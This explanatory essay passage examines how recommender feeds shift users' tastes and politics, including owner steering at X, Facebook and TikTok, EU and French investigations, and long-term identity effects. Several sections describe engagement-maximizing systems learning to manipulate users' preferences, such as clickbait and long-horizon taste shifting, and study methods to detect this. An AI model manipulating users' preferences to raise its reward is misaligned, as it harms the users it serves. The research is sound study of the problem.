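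The software did not plan this, and participants did not have to change their minds for it to happen. The list changed, but each person saw only one list per topic, so readers' tastes could have stayed the same. Someone who looked only at clicks might have concluded that the public was becoming radicalized, but D'Ignazi and colleagues say that they measured consumption, not opinions. Their second rule was also extreme, since its bonus of 100 points for a like is far larger than any gap between the positive weights in X's formula. They introduced the bonus and the separate lists together, so only their simulations can indicate how much each contributed. Separate lists mattered more for polarization in those simulations.

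### Why a short horizon is not enough

Long horizons can make it worthwhile for a system to change people, and limiting the horizon can prevent this in some cases. In the video app example, a system that counted fewer than 14 showings would keep showing the user cooking clips. Clickbait shows why this safeguard does not work in general.

Suppose a reader who trusts an app clicks on 40% of its honest headlines and 50% of its exaggerated ones. After an exaggerated headline disappoints her, she becomes wary and clicks on only 10% of honest headlines and 20% of exaggerated ones. A system that considers only the next click will choose exaggerated headlines both before and after she becomes wary, because she is more likely to click on them in either case. Over ten showings, it gets an average of 2.3 clicks, whereas showing only honest headlines would get 4.

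The short-sighted system has changed its user for the worse and lost clicks as a result. A longer horizon would have prevented this, because the system would have taken the later loss of clicks into account. The clickbait example comes from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, though the numbers here are invented. They report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons, so the practice that worries Russell was partly an attempt to treat users better.

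The same paper explains why researchers have given conflicting advice about horizons. A longer horizon lets a system learn kinds of influence that take many steps. It also gives the system time to make up for what it loses by influencing users, which is why the rants become worthwhile. But a longer horizon also makes the system account for harm that eventually reduces engagement, such as the harm from clickbait. Which effect is larger varies, so no single horizon is safe in every case.

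A system that maximizes clicks over a long horizon can learn to avoid only the harms that reduce clicks, such as leaving readers feeling cheated. A user who develops a taste for rants clicks more, and the click count doesn't distinguish her from someone who has found a hobby she loves. Telling them apart requires a view of which of a user's preferences should count, and the 2024 paper concludes that no simple rule supplies one.

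### Predicting the change before releasing a feed

Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose that before a company releases a new recommender system, it should estimate how the system would change its users and compare those changes with ones the company has reason to think harmless. The estimate requires only records that platforms already keep.

1. The company collects past histories, consisting of the lists that users saw and the items they chose.
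2. It trains a model on them to infer a user's current tastes from their history and predict what they will choose next. For this it has to assume a rule connecting tastes with choices.
3. It lets the proposed system offer a list to the model, which makes a choice. The company adds that choice to the history and repeats the process.
4. After many such runs, it averages the results to see where people's tastes would go.

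The researchers call changes that they trust to be harmless "safe shifts". The cruder of their two versions is no change at all, so any departure from a user's starting tastes is suspect. The other is the change that would occur if the user received random recommendations. They call this the "natural" shift and use it as a stand-in for life without a recommender system.

One way to measure how far a feed departs from a safe shift is to take the items a user chose under the feed and estimate how well they would have suited the tastes the user would otherwise have had. The measured departure is large for someone who happily watches rants but would have disliked them if the feed had not changed her.

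The idea was tested on simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle. Users chose less randomly when their tastes were in certain parts of the circle, so a system could earn more engagement by moving their tastes there. The table gives total scores for four systems. The two with a penalty had to give equal weight to satisfying the user's starting, "natural" and current tastes.

| System | Suits current tastes (engagement) | Suits starting tastes | Suits "natural" tastes |
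|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Counts long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next choice only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system without a penalty got the most engagement by gathering users in one part of the circle, where they enjoyed things that their earlier selves would on balance have disliked. The system that counted only the next choice moved users in the same direction, but less far. With the penalty, the long-term system kept users much closer to both kinds of safe shift.

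Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of almost 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily. The short-sighted system with a penalty may be a more realistic compromise. It scored better than the ordinary short-sighted system in all three columns, though the researchers consider its behaviour somewhat arbitrary.

Those figures come from systems trained directly on the simulated users and scored with full knowledge of how the users' tastes worked. A real company would have to rely on a model of its users for both training and scoring. When the researchers did the same, using a model trained on 7,500 histories of ten choices each, the penalty still worked, and the model ranked the systems in the right order. But it overestimated how well the worst system, the long-term one without a penalty, would suit users' starting tastes, giving it a score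 of 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. A company that used the model to decide whether a feed was acceptable, and not just which of two feeds was better, could have approved one that it should have rejected.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers say they chose a setting in which a long-term system would benefit from manipulating them. The results show that the check can work, but not how often real feeds would fail it. Real people's tastes also depend on their beliefs about the world. The simulation left these out, and a model might need far more data to capture them.

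The safe shifts are also debatable because they are based on a random feed, which is still a feed, and one that nobody would choose. If someone came to love opera through good recommendations, the method would penalize the system for her new taste, because a random feed would probably never have led her there. The researchers accept this drawback because they think it is better to flag some harmless changes than to give every change a value of zero, as they say current systems do.

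A company that applied the method to its own records could compare the model's predicted choices with what users went on to choose. It could not check the inferred tastes this way, because nobody can observe them directly.

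## When owners steer the feed on purpose

The people who run a company can change its ranking software on purpose, but the software might also learn to change users' views without anyone at the company wanting it to. Critics of X, Facebook and TikTok often say that a feed favours one side "by design", which can mean at least four things, each needing its own evidence.

| Meaning | What would establish it |
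|---|---|
| Political aim: an owner wants a political result and sets the ranking to get it | Instructions or testimony naming that result, or a change to the ranking that has no other plausible purpose |
| Favoured accounts: an owner boosts certain accounts for another reason, such as vanity or money | A special rule for those accounts, and evidence of the motive |
| Tolerated side effect: the company knows about a political effect and keeps it | Internal research that decision-makers saw, followed by a decision to leave the ranking alone |
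| Unexamined effect: the company could have found out and did not look | Evidence that it had the data and a reason to check, but ran no check |

An outside audit can show that a feed promotes conservatives, but not which of these four is the reason, because any of them could produce the same feed. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from leaked documents, former employees and regulators who can demand records. A case can also move from one row to another. For example, if a company looks for an effect it hadn't examined before, finds it and does nothing, it is now tolerating a side effect.

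### Elon Musk's own posts

The best-documented boost on X followed a post about the Super Bowl. In February 2023, less than four months after Musk bought Twitter, he and President Biden both posted support for the same team. Biden's post got nearly 29 million views and Musk's about 9.1 million. According to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, Musk flew back to California to demand an explanation, his deputies told engineers they would lose their jobs if they didn't fix the problem, and about 80 people worked on it. By Monday afternoon the software was multiplying the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000 and exempting him from the rules that stop one account from filling the feed.

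Musk called the report "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'*). He said six months of data on his likes and views showed no unusual boost, and that a bug had briefly made replies as prominent as ordinary posts. Platformer's reporters, who had interviewed insiders and obtained documents, stood by their story. The bug could explain why people saw so many of Musk's replies, but it would presumably have promoted everyone else's replies too, and users complained about Musk in particular.

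If Platformer is right, this is a case of favoured accounts. The reported motive was attention, and there may also have been a real fault, since some engineers estimated that Musk's posts were appearing only about half as often as they should. But a boost that an owner orders out of vanity also promotes whatever he posts later. Platformer reported that a smaller multiplier was still in place the next day, and nobody outside the company knows how long it lasted.

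Musk endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July 2024, shortly after the attempt to assassinate Trump. Graham and Andrejevic, two Australian media researchers, compared engagement with prominent political accounts before and after that date. Views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, reposts by 238% and likes by 186%, which Graham says were much larger increases than other accounts saw. The researchers suggested that X might have adjusted its ranking to favour Musk.

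The figures don't fit that explanation very well. If they are averages over the same posts, likes per view rose by about 20% and reposts per view by about 42%. Pushing posts to people who had shown no interest in them should have lowered both rates. The increase looks more like what happens when a famous man is in the news and his supporters engage more with his posts, although a boost aimed at those supporters could produce the same increase.

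The result for other politicians is more suggestive. Engagement rose for all the political accounts after 13 July, possibly because of the election, but Republican-leaning accounts gained more views than Democratic-leaning ones. According to Infopackets' *X Boosted Elon Musk's Posts, Researchers Suggest*, the researchers saw this as a possible bias in recommendations. The Republican advantage appeared in views but not in likes or reposts. A change in ranking would produce roughly that pattern, but curiosity about a party whose candidate had just been shot could also produce it. Tech Policy Press' *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* calls the findings preliminary and says how far Musk used X to shape the debate before the election "remains an open question".

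Musk can also influence politics without changing how X ranks posts. He had 241.5 million followers in October 2026, when France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, accused him of orchestrating online harassment of European leaders. As AFP's *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling* (2026) describes it, the accusation was mostly about what Musk posts and how quickly X spreads it, so proving it would not show that anyone had altered the feed.

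### What X's code can and cannot show

X's published code provides some evidence about whether the company steers its feed for political ends. None of the predictions in its scoring formula is about a party or a political view. But when Twitter first released code in 2023, readers found labels in it that marked whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk. Twitter's engineers said they had used the labels only to measure how changes affected different groups, and they then deleted the labels. If that is true, the labels are evidence against a political aim. They also show that the company could check for effects on each party, so it could not easily claim later that it had no way of knowing about them.

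Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined how much an outsider can learn from the code X released in 2025, about 615,000 lines. They worked backwards from the finished feed, tracing each decision to the software and data behind it. At 13 points they could trace no further, because the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect, and X's growing use of its Grok language model made inspection harder.

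One small gap is a setting, kept outside the published code, that lets X override the 75% factor for posts from strangers. An owner could use such a setting to help one account or one kind of post without changing the public code. The weights that X released in August fill one of the gaps that Bekavac and Mayer describe, but outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the published code.

So a line in X's code that promoted one party would be strong evidence of a political aim, but the absence of such a line doesn't rule out steering elsewhere.

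### A skew older than its owner

The strongest evidence against a political aim at X is that Huszár and colleagues measured the tilt to the right in 2020, two years before Musk bought the company, so he can't have caused it. Twitter's managers at the time had no obvious wish to help conservatives, many of whom accused them of the opposite bias, and they published the result themselves. Most likely, some feature of engagement ranking, perhaps the weight given to replies, happened to favour the right.

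Musk has less of an excuse than this might suggest, because it was already public knowledge when he took over Twitter in late 2022 that its ranking tilted to the right. If the tilt continued, it was at best a side effect he tolerated. Gauthier and colleagues' 2023 experiment still found the tilt, and the audit of X during the 2024 election found a right-leaning slant in the feeds of new accounts, which had no history for the software to base its ranking on.

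These studies used different methods, users and countries, so they don't show whether the tilt grew under Musk. Musk also let banned far-right figures back onto the platform. That decision was deliberate and had political consequences, but it changed who was posting, so even an unchanged ranking algorithm would have had more far-right posts to promote.

### Facebook's warnings and Meta's reversals

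The evidence of a tolerated side effect is clearer for Facebook because many of its internal documents leaked. In January 2018 the company announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Facebook then gave a like one point, a reaction such as an angry face five, and a substantial comment thirty. Facebook said the purpose was to bring friends and family closer together. According to the leaked documents, managers were also worried that people were commenting and posting less.

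Facebook's data scientists warned that the ranking change was having unhealthy effects on politics and news. European political parties had told the company that they were posting more attacks because attacks now reached more people. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. This is one party's estimate of its own posts, and it doesn't measure changes in readers' beliefs. But it gave Facebook a direct report that its ranking change had altered political speech.

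Staff proposed removing the part of the formula that rewarded posts likely to be shared and reshared, and Facebook removed it for political and health posts in 2020. According to an internal note reported by the Journal, Mark Zuckerberg did not want to extend the fix if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions. The company replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is a fair answer to anyone who blames Facebook for polarization as a whole, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint that the company knew it was rewarding attacks and fixed only part of the problem.

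An earlier episode came closer to a political aim. The Journal reported in 2020 that when Facebook was preparing to cut political news in late 2017, executives feared that the change would hurt right-wing sites most. Engineers redesigned it so that left-leaning sites such as Mother Jones lost more than originally planned, and Zuckerberg approved. Facebook said that it had not made changes intended to affect individual publishers. Even on the Journal's account, the executives may have wanted to avoid accusations of bias more than to help the right. But even with a commercial motive, the choice would still have been political, because they would have based it on how the change divided losses between left and right.

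Meta has since reduced political content as a whole, then increased it again. Facebook began reducing it in 2021, saying users had asked for less. In 2024 Instagram and Threads stopped recommending political posts from accounts people didn't follow, unless they opted in. In January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Zuckerberg announced that political content was coming back. He described the election as a cultural tipping point and said users wanted to see political content again. Trump said "probably" when asked whether Meta had changed its policies because of his threats against Zuckerberg.

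Meta made all of these changes deliberately and announced them. Nobody has established that they had a partisan aim. A general cut in political recommendations could still affect newcomers much more than well-known incumbents, because newcomers depend on reaching people who don't already follow them. Meta could measure this difference with data it already has.

### TikTok under two owners

American politicians long suspected that China could use TikTok's feed for propaganda, because the Chinese company ByteDance owned it. When the law forcing a sale of the American business reached an appeals court in 2024, the US government based its argument on what China could do, and acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States.

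Outside studies have not settled the matter. The Network Contagion Research Institute, a group linked to Rutgers University, reported in 2023 that hashtags on subjects sensitive to Beijing, such as Tibet and the Tiananmen Square protests, were far rarer on TikTok than on Instagram. TikTok objected that users create hashtags and that Instagram is older. The objection has force, because a hashtag count can't separate what people post from what the company promotes. Ibrahim and colleagues ran 323 automated accounts during the 2024 American election and reported in 2025 that TikTok's recommendations leaned Republican. Few people had accused ByteDance of wanting that, which is a reason not to infer an owner's wishes from a feed's slant.

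There is good evidence that TikTok favoured particular accounts for business reasons. Forbes reported in 2023 that staff could "heat" a video by picking it by hand and raising its views to a chosen number, and that heated videos made up 1–2% of daily views. Employees used heating to win over influencers and brands. TikTok confirmed that it promoted some videos, and said it did so to diversify what people saw and to introduce celebrities and new creators.

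In January 2026 a joint venture took over TikTok's American business. Its leading investors were the American companies Oracle and Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. Within days, users complained that videos critical of Trump and of immigration agents were getting no views, and California's governor called for an investigation. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre. It's impossible to tell from the complaints alone whether the cause was a fault or censorship, because they came from people whose political videos had failed. An outage should have hurt cookery videos as badly as political ones, so comparing the two over the same hours would be a good test.

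### Where the investigations stand

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to elections and public debate. The European Commission enforces these duties, and French prosecutors are pursuing X separately under criminal law. The table shows the position as of early December 2026.

| Investigation | Stage |
|---|---|
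| EU: X's transparency | Breach found; fine of €120 million in December 2025 |
| EU: X's recommender system | Open since December 2023; no finding announced |
| EU: the Grok chatbot on X | Open since January 2026; undecided |
| Paris: alleged abuse of X's algorithm | Investigating judges in charge since May 2026; no verdict |
| EU: TikTok and elections | Open since December 2024; no finding announced |
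| EU: TikTok's "rabbit holes" | Preliminary finding of a breach in November 2026 |

The Commission fined X for breaking transparency rules, Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026) reports, so the fine isn't proof that X manipulates its feed, though people sometimes take it that way. In July the EU accepted the corrective measures that X proposed, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). The Commission is investigating the ranking separately, and in January it extended that investigation to cover X's switch to a recommender system based on Grok, as CGTN's *EU investigates Grok and X's recommender systems* (2026) reports. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks, and doesn't have to show that Musk wanted any political result.

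The French case comes closer to an allegation of intent. Police searched X's Paris office in February over alleged offences that included boosting far-right content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear when prosecutors summoned him for questioning in April. In May, prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk and his companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Under French law, a formal investigation requires serious evidence but is not a finding of guilt. A deputy prosecutor was still calling for one in late August, Noude reported in *Elon Musk* (2026). Musk denies the accusations and calls the investigation "politically motivated".

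The November finding against TikTok is the most advanced official action on any recommender system, and it concerns mental health rather than politics. According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), Commission officials told reporters that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The Commission says that the feed recommends more videos about sadness or body image as someone interacts with them more. TikTok had identified some of these risks in its own assessments, but the Commission concluded that the company had not analysed them properly or put adequate safeguards in place.

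Martin also describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, which showed that the company had left about 10% of its users, as a control group, without a feature meant to limit repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A control group lets a company find out whether a safeguard works, so TikTok was investigating the problem. It is harder to say how long a company may go on withholding a safeguard once it has reason to think the safeguard helps. Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, reports that TikTok called the EU's findings "fundamentally inaccurate". TikTok can challenge them before a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue.

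### Is intended influence worse?

Suppose two platforms each move 1% of their users towards the same party. The first platform's owner intended this, while the second owner wanted more viewing time, learned about the political effect from his staff and let it continue. The effect on users' opinions and on the election is the same in both cases.

One old answer, the doctrine of double effect, holds that causing a harm as a side effect can be permissible even when aiming at it would be wrong. The philosopher Warren Quinn's version fits this case. The first owner is using people as instruments, because his plan works only if their opinions shift, while the second owner's plan would work just as well if nobody's opinion shifted. The difference is also practical, because if the first owner's change stopped having its political effect, he would look for another one that did, whereas the second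 owner would not notice.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that we can usually learn much more from a person's intentions about their character than about whether their act was permissible. Users can complain that a company moved their views for its own ends when it could have avoided doing so, and this complaint is nearly as apt when the change is a side effect of seeking profit as when the owner intends it. The side effect may also last longer than deliberate steering, because a partisan owner can change sides or sell the platform, but every later owner will have a reason to keep a side effect that is profitable.

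People's intuitions about whether an effect was intentional are unreliable, because they depend partly on whether the effect was bad. The philosopher Joshua Knobe told people a story in which a company chairman learns that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and goes ahead. 82% of people said he had harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, and he cared just as little, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. Facebook's managers were in much the same position as the chairman, so someone who says that Facebook divided people "by design" may be saying that the effect was bad, rather than that anyone at Facebook was trying to cause it.

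Other things being equal, a political aim seems worse than a nonpolitical one, particularly when the owner hides it. Readers of a partisan newspaper can allow for its politics, but a user who sees only her own feed cannot easily notice a tilt. Other things are seldom equal, though. A large effect that a company knows about and could easily remove is more serious than an owner's clumsy attempt to win more attention for his football posts. It matters a great deal how easily the company could remove the effect, and Facebook's partial fix counts against the company because it showed that a remedy was available.

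### Who answers for an effect nobody chose

If nobody intended or even noticed an effect, it is hard to find a person to blame. One engineer chose a weight, another trained the model, a manager approved a test that raised engagement, politicians wrote the angry posts, and users replied to them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines make the problem worse because the people who build them can't fully predict what they will do. He called the result a responsibility gap.

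But a company can have a duty to find and correct an effect even if none of its employees did anything blameworthy. It has that duty because it chooses what its software maximizes, earns money from the result and holds the only data that could reveal the effect. The Digital Services Act takes roughly this approach. The Commission can fine a platform for a negligent breach as well as an intentional one, so failing to examine a risk can break the law.

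Such a duty is hard to enforce when companies decide what to examine. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its service. She argues that the law will not work if platforms can choose which parts of their systems to leave out. Because every ranking helps somebody, the right amount of political tilt is much harder to define than the harm in her example, sexualized images, which is beyond dispute.

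Companies also have a reason not to study their own ranking systems. Facebook's research on its ranking was leaked and became evidence against it, and Twitter's audit produced headlines about bias. If regulators punished companies only for problems they knew about, the safest choice would be not to look for any. Regulators could avoid this by requiring every large platform to publish the same measurement each year. The amplification figure from Twitter's audit would be a reasonable start.

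## What is known about change over years

Measuring a feed's tilt every year would describe its posts, not its readers. Experiments on readers have lasted from days to about six months, but many people have used feeds since their teens. It is harder to say whether years of use have changed who they are, partly because "who they are" can mean several things.

### Three senses of identity

Philosophers often use "identity" to mean being the same individual over time. They ask, for example, what makes a woman of fifty the same individual as the girl in her school photograph. A tradition going back to John Locke answers that memory and consciousness connect the two. Feeds don't threaten identity in this sense. A woman who moves from the political left to the right over ten years of scrolling is still the same individual, because otherwise we could not say that she had changed.

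Identity can also mean belonging to a social or political group, such as a religion, an ethnic group or, in the case of partisanship, a party.

The word also refers to the story a person tells about who they are. Cadelo (2026), in *Algorithmic identity and the narrative constitution of the self*, describes telling this story as selecting, interpreting and connecting the events of a life so that they make sense together. People revise the story, for instance when an illness changes how they see the years before it, but they can't rewrite it at will. Other people also influence it. A man may think of himself as a writer while his friends don't, because they have never seen him publish anything.

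People worry that feeds change both the groups users belong to and how users understand their own lives. We can infer little about one from evidence about the other, because someone can vote the same way for thirty years and still come to see himself quite differently.

### Twitter's early spread and the vote

In the study of political change that covers the longest period, *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*, Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz (2024) examined whether Twitter had affected votes in American elections up to 2020. They could not simply compare places with many and few Twitter users, because users were younger, more urban and more educated than other Americans, and leaned Democratic anyway. They needed to find a reason, unrelated to politics, why some counties had more users than others.

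In March 2007, a year after its launch, Twitter promoted itself at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas, and began to grow much faster. People who joined that month brought in others where they lived, and a county with 10% more of these joiners still had about 5% more Twitter users in 2014–15.

Counties with people who follow an arts and technology festival may be unusual, so the researchers compared the festival's followers who joined Twitter in March 2007 with those who had joined earlier. Only the number of March joiners predicted how many people in a county used Twitter later. The study depends mainly on this comparison, which involves few counties. About 155 of some 3,000 had any March joiners, and only 20 had earlier followers but no March joiners.

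Trump's share of the vote in both 2016 and 2020 was about 0.2 percentage points lower where the festival had led to 10% more Twitter users. The interval for 2016 was roughly 0.05 to 0.4 points. Only about a quarter of American adults used Twitter, so the effect per user was larger than the effect on the overall vote. The researchers estimate that about one in twelve users who voted for Hillary Clinton would not have done so without Twitter. This is smaller than the estimated effect of Fox News in the other direction.

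The number of March joiners did not predict presidential election results from 1924 to 2012, which suggests that these counties were not already different politically. It also did not predict House and Senate results, even in 2016 and 2020. If the counties had merely been drifting left, Republican congressional candidates should have lost votes too.

Fujiwara and colleagues conclude that the effect was specific to Trump. Surveys suggest it came from independents and moderates. Tweets about Trump were 70% more likely to lean Democratic than Republican, and his own tweets may have put moderates off.

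Twitter seems to have changed how some people voted on one candidate without turning them against his party, which is closer to a change of opinion on an issue than a change of political identity. The 2012 result also counts against the idea that the effects of use build up steadily over years, because Twitter already had a large audience by then and had no detectable effect on the vote.

### A platform's existence and its ranking

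The study measures the effect of having Twitter at all, including what people posted and whom they followed. Ranking can't account for much of the effect in 2016, because Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed only that year. The effect was about the same in 2020, after four more years of ranking, but the two elections differed in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence of what ranking added.

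Twitter's own audit found that ranking in 2020 favoured the mainstream right. This is compatible with a loss of votes for Trump, because a platform whose users are mostly on the left can move votes to the left even if its ranking pushes somewhat the other way. In 2018, 60% of American Twitter users were Democrats and 35% were Republicans, according to survey figures that Fujiwara and colleagues cite.

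The early history of Facebook separates the two effects more clearly. Facebook opened to American colleges at different times, so Braghieri, Makarin and Levy, in *Social Media and Mental Health*, could compare students at colleges that had it with students at colleges that didn't have it yet. Its arrival increased symptoms of poor mental health, especially depression. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that the site then had profiles and friends but no feed of content, so ranking can't have caused the harm. The outcome isn't political, but the same method could measure political effects wherever a platform arrived in stages.

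Different platforms can also shift votes in opposite directions. In the 2020 experiment in which people left Facebook before the election, the estimates implied that being off the site lowered Trump's share of the vote by about one percentage point (Nieman Lab, 2024). If that uncertain result is right, Facebook helped Trump in the same election in which Twitter hurt him, and social media has no single effect.

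*Fanning the Flames of Hate*, by Müller and Schwarz, reports that anti-refugee posts on Facebook in Germany predicted more attacks on refugees in towns where more people used social media than in otherwise similar towns. The link weakened during internet outages, which is good evidence that being online mattered, but it doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. The weakening also suggests that part of the effect depended on what people were seeing at the time rather than on a lasting change in them.

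### Why short effects cannot be multiplied

In the experiment on X, switching on the algorithmic feed for seven weeks moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations to the right. The effect can't keep accumulating at that rate for years. Over five years, or about 37 such periods, it would move the average user 4.4 standard deviations to the right, beyond all but a handful of people in a million, and nothing like that has happened.

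How much of it adds up depends on how much survives. Suppose each period adds a shift d, and a fraction r of the earlier shift carries over into the next period. After n periods,

total shift = d × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

If everything survives, the total is n × d. The table uses the result from X for d, but the survival rates are invented.

| Part of the shift that survives each seven weeks | After seven weeks | After five years |
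|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 s.d. | 0.12 s.d. |
| Half | 0.12 s.d. | 0.24 s.d. |
| 90% | 0.12 s.d. | 1.18 s.d. |
| All | 0.12 s.d. | 4.44 s.d. |

A seven-week experiment gives the same answer in every row, so it can't show which row is closest to the truth.

Some weak evidence suggests that effects level off early. On X, newcomers to the algorithmic feed ended up with much the same opinions as its long-time users, though the two groups were different kinds of people. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), which tested redesigned feeds over several months, found that they reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. Its researchers suspect that this effect had already leveled off, because users take about three months to respond to a platform change.

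Researchers who had people leave Facebook in 2020 found no effect on polarization and concluded that any effect "is either small or accumulates over a longer period" (Nieman Lab).

The economists Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that affective polarization in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or roughly 0.026 a year. Even if one cause produced the entire rise, its effect over three months would be less than 0.01 standard deviations, which is too small for even Meta's very large experiments to detect. Their null results therefore leave open whether Facebook has a slow effect. But the trend gives little reason to suspect one, because it began decades before social media, and between 1996 and 2012 polarization grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet.

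Other influences can also cancel a shift. A user who drifts right on X may change jobs, marry, watch television or live through a recession, and any of these might move her back. On the other hand, multiplying an experiment's result to estimate change over years could give too low a figure, because experiments on scattered individuals miss effects that spread from one user to another.

A feed does not stay the same for five years. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) tracks political posts over several years of changes to Facebook's ranking, including the 2021 update that cut political content. In one of its estimates, the volume of political posts was 4.2% higher within a year of an update. Even an unchanged ranking rule can have different effects at different times. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*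 estimates that a chronological feed would have increased engagement in about a third of the months it examined, so a one-month experiment could easily find the opposite of what usually happens.

The mix of people using a platform also changes over time. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020-2024* (2025) found that in 2020, people who favoured the Democrats used Twitter more than people who favoured the Republicans did, while in 2024, when the platform was called X, the reverse was true. This could have happened without anyone changing their mind, if Democrats left and Republicans joined.

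### How an early effect could last

An effect is more likely to last if something keeps renewing it. The accounts people followed may do this on X, and the software's record of a user may do something similar on TikTok.

TikTok's main feed, the For You page, infers users' interests from signals such as how long they watch each video, without needing them to choose whom to follow. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how much control users have over the feed by running their own accounts and sending the app signals of interest or disinterest. After the researchers stopped signalling disinterest in a topic, it dominated many of the accounts' feeds again.

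One explanation is that the old interest remained in the accounts' stored profiles. A teenager who watches diet videos all winter and skips them all spring might then see them return in the summer, when she is no longer trying to avoid them. If she watches a few, the feedback loop between clicks and recommendations starts again. A topic could also come back because it is popular with everybody. Test accounts have no opinions, so the experiment shows that exposure can return but can't show whether a person's earlier views return with it.

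### The feed as a picture of the self

A feed might also affect people's life stories by giving them a picture of themselves. For *The Algorithmic Crystal* (2022), Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues interviewed 24 students in California who used TikTok, most in their late teens or twenties. One said "the algorithm is just you," and most believed the software had learned who they were from what they watched.

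These users wanted the platform's picture of them to be up to date. One had been a great Disney fan at 16 and was sick of an Instagram page that still showed her nothing else. A few thought the picture was accurate but didn't like it, for example when it reflected an interest in snack foods that they considered unhealthy. Some tried to change it. For example, a white student who noticed that she was seeing mostly white people began clicking "like" on videos by Black creators.

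The feed also made some users feel they belonged to a group. A Mexican woman who had struggled to learn Spanish came across videos by others who loved the culture but couldn't speak the language. She was glad to find so many of them, and this mattered to her even with little conversation.

Other interviews found that a feed's picture of its users can be too narrow. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) summarizes a study of 16 LGBTQ+ users whose feeds affirmed their identities in some ways and violated them in others. *We're not all construction workers* (2024) argues that TikTok creates a space for Latine (a gender-neutral term for Latino) people in the United States but oversimplifies a varied group. In *Why's Everyone on TikTok Now?* (2022), Bhandari and Bimo examined the app, interviewed 14 users, and introduced the term "algorithmized self" for the kind of self-making they found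 there.

The philosophers Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that recommender systems may change people by sorting them into broad categories and then making those categories more important to them. For example, a woman who clicks on a few news stories gets more news, and may come to think of herself as someone who follows the news closely, though it had never been a large part of her life. They also accept that the software's picture of her may sometimes be more accurate than her own, since people are poor judges of their own tastes.

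Cadelo is more worried about what the profile leaves out. A woman who spent a year out of work can explain why and fit the year into her life, but the profile a job site uses to select advertisements shows only a gap. Cadelo also argues that users can't revise the software's version of their past the way they can revise their own.

Cadelo's claim seems too strong. The students in California were trying to revise the picture, and several thought they had succeeded. The TikTok experiment suggests a weaker version of the claim, that users can correct the picture but may have to keep doing so.

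Interviews can show that some people treat the feed as evidence about themselves, and what they do when they disagree with it, but not that the feed changed them. Lee and colleagues had no comparison group, and their participants were active users who signed up for a "TikTok Study" to earn course credit. If a woman says that TikTok knows she loves frogs, she may have loved them all along, learned to love them from the videos, or come to believe she loves them because the app showed them to her. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people randomly chosen labels, supposedly based on their feeds, and checking whether they later described themselves that way. Lee and colleagues cite research by French which indicates that information from an algorithm can change how people see themselves, but a same-day change doesn't establish a lasting change in how they tell their life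 story.

### The study that would settle the question

None of these studies randomly assigned people to feeds for years and then asked about their politics, moral convictions and sense of who they are. A study that did might work as follows.

1. A platform randomly assigns new users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed when they open their first account, before either feed has influenced whom they follow.
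2. Independent researchers survey them at the start and every year for at least five years, including those who leave the platform. Otherwise, people driven away by one of the feeds would drop out of the comparison.
3. After two years, the platform moves a random half of each group to the other feed, which shows whether earlier effects last.
4. In some randomly chosen towns, nearly everyone gets the same feed, which captures effects that spread through friends and through the people who write the posts.

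The surveys would have to measure issue opinions, partisanship and moral convictions separately, and let people describe themselves in their own words. A questionnaire about parties could miss a change in someone's life story.

A longer study could also need fewer participants. To have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.026 standard deviations after one year, researchers would need about 23,000 people in each group. If the effect grew by that much every year, it would reach 0.13 after five years, and fewer than 1,000 people in each group would be enough, not counting dropouts. If it levelled off instead, the yearly surveys would show when.

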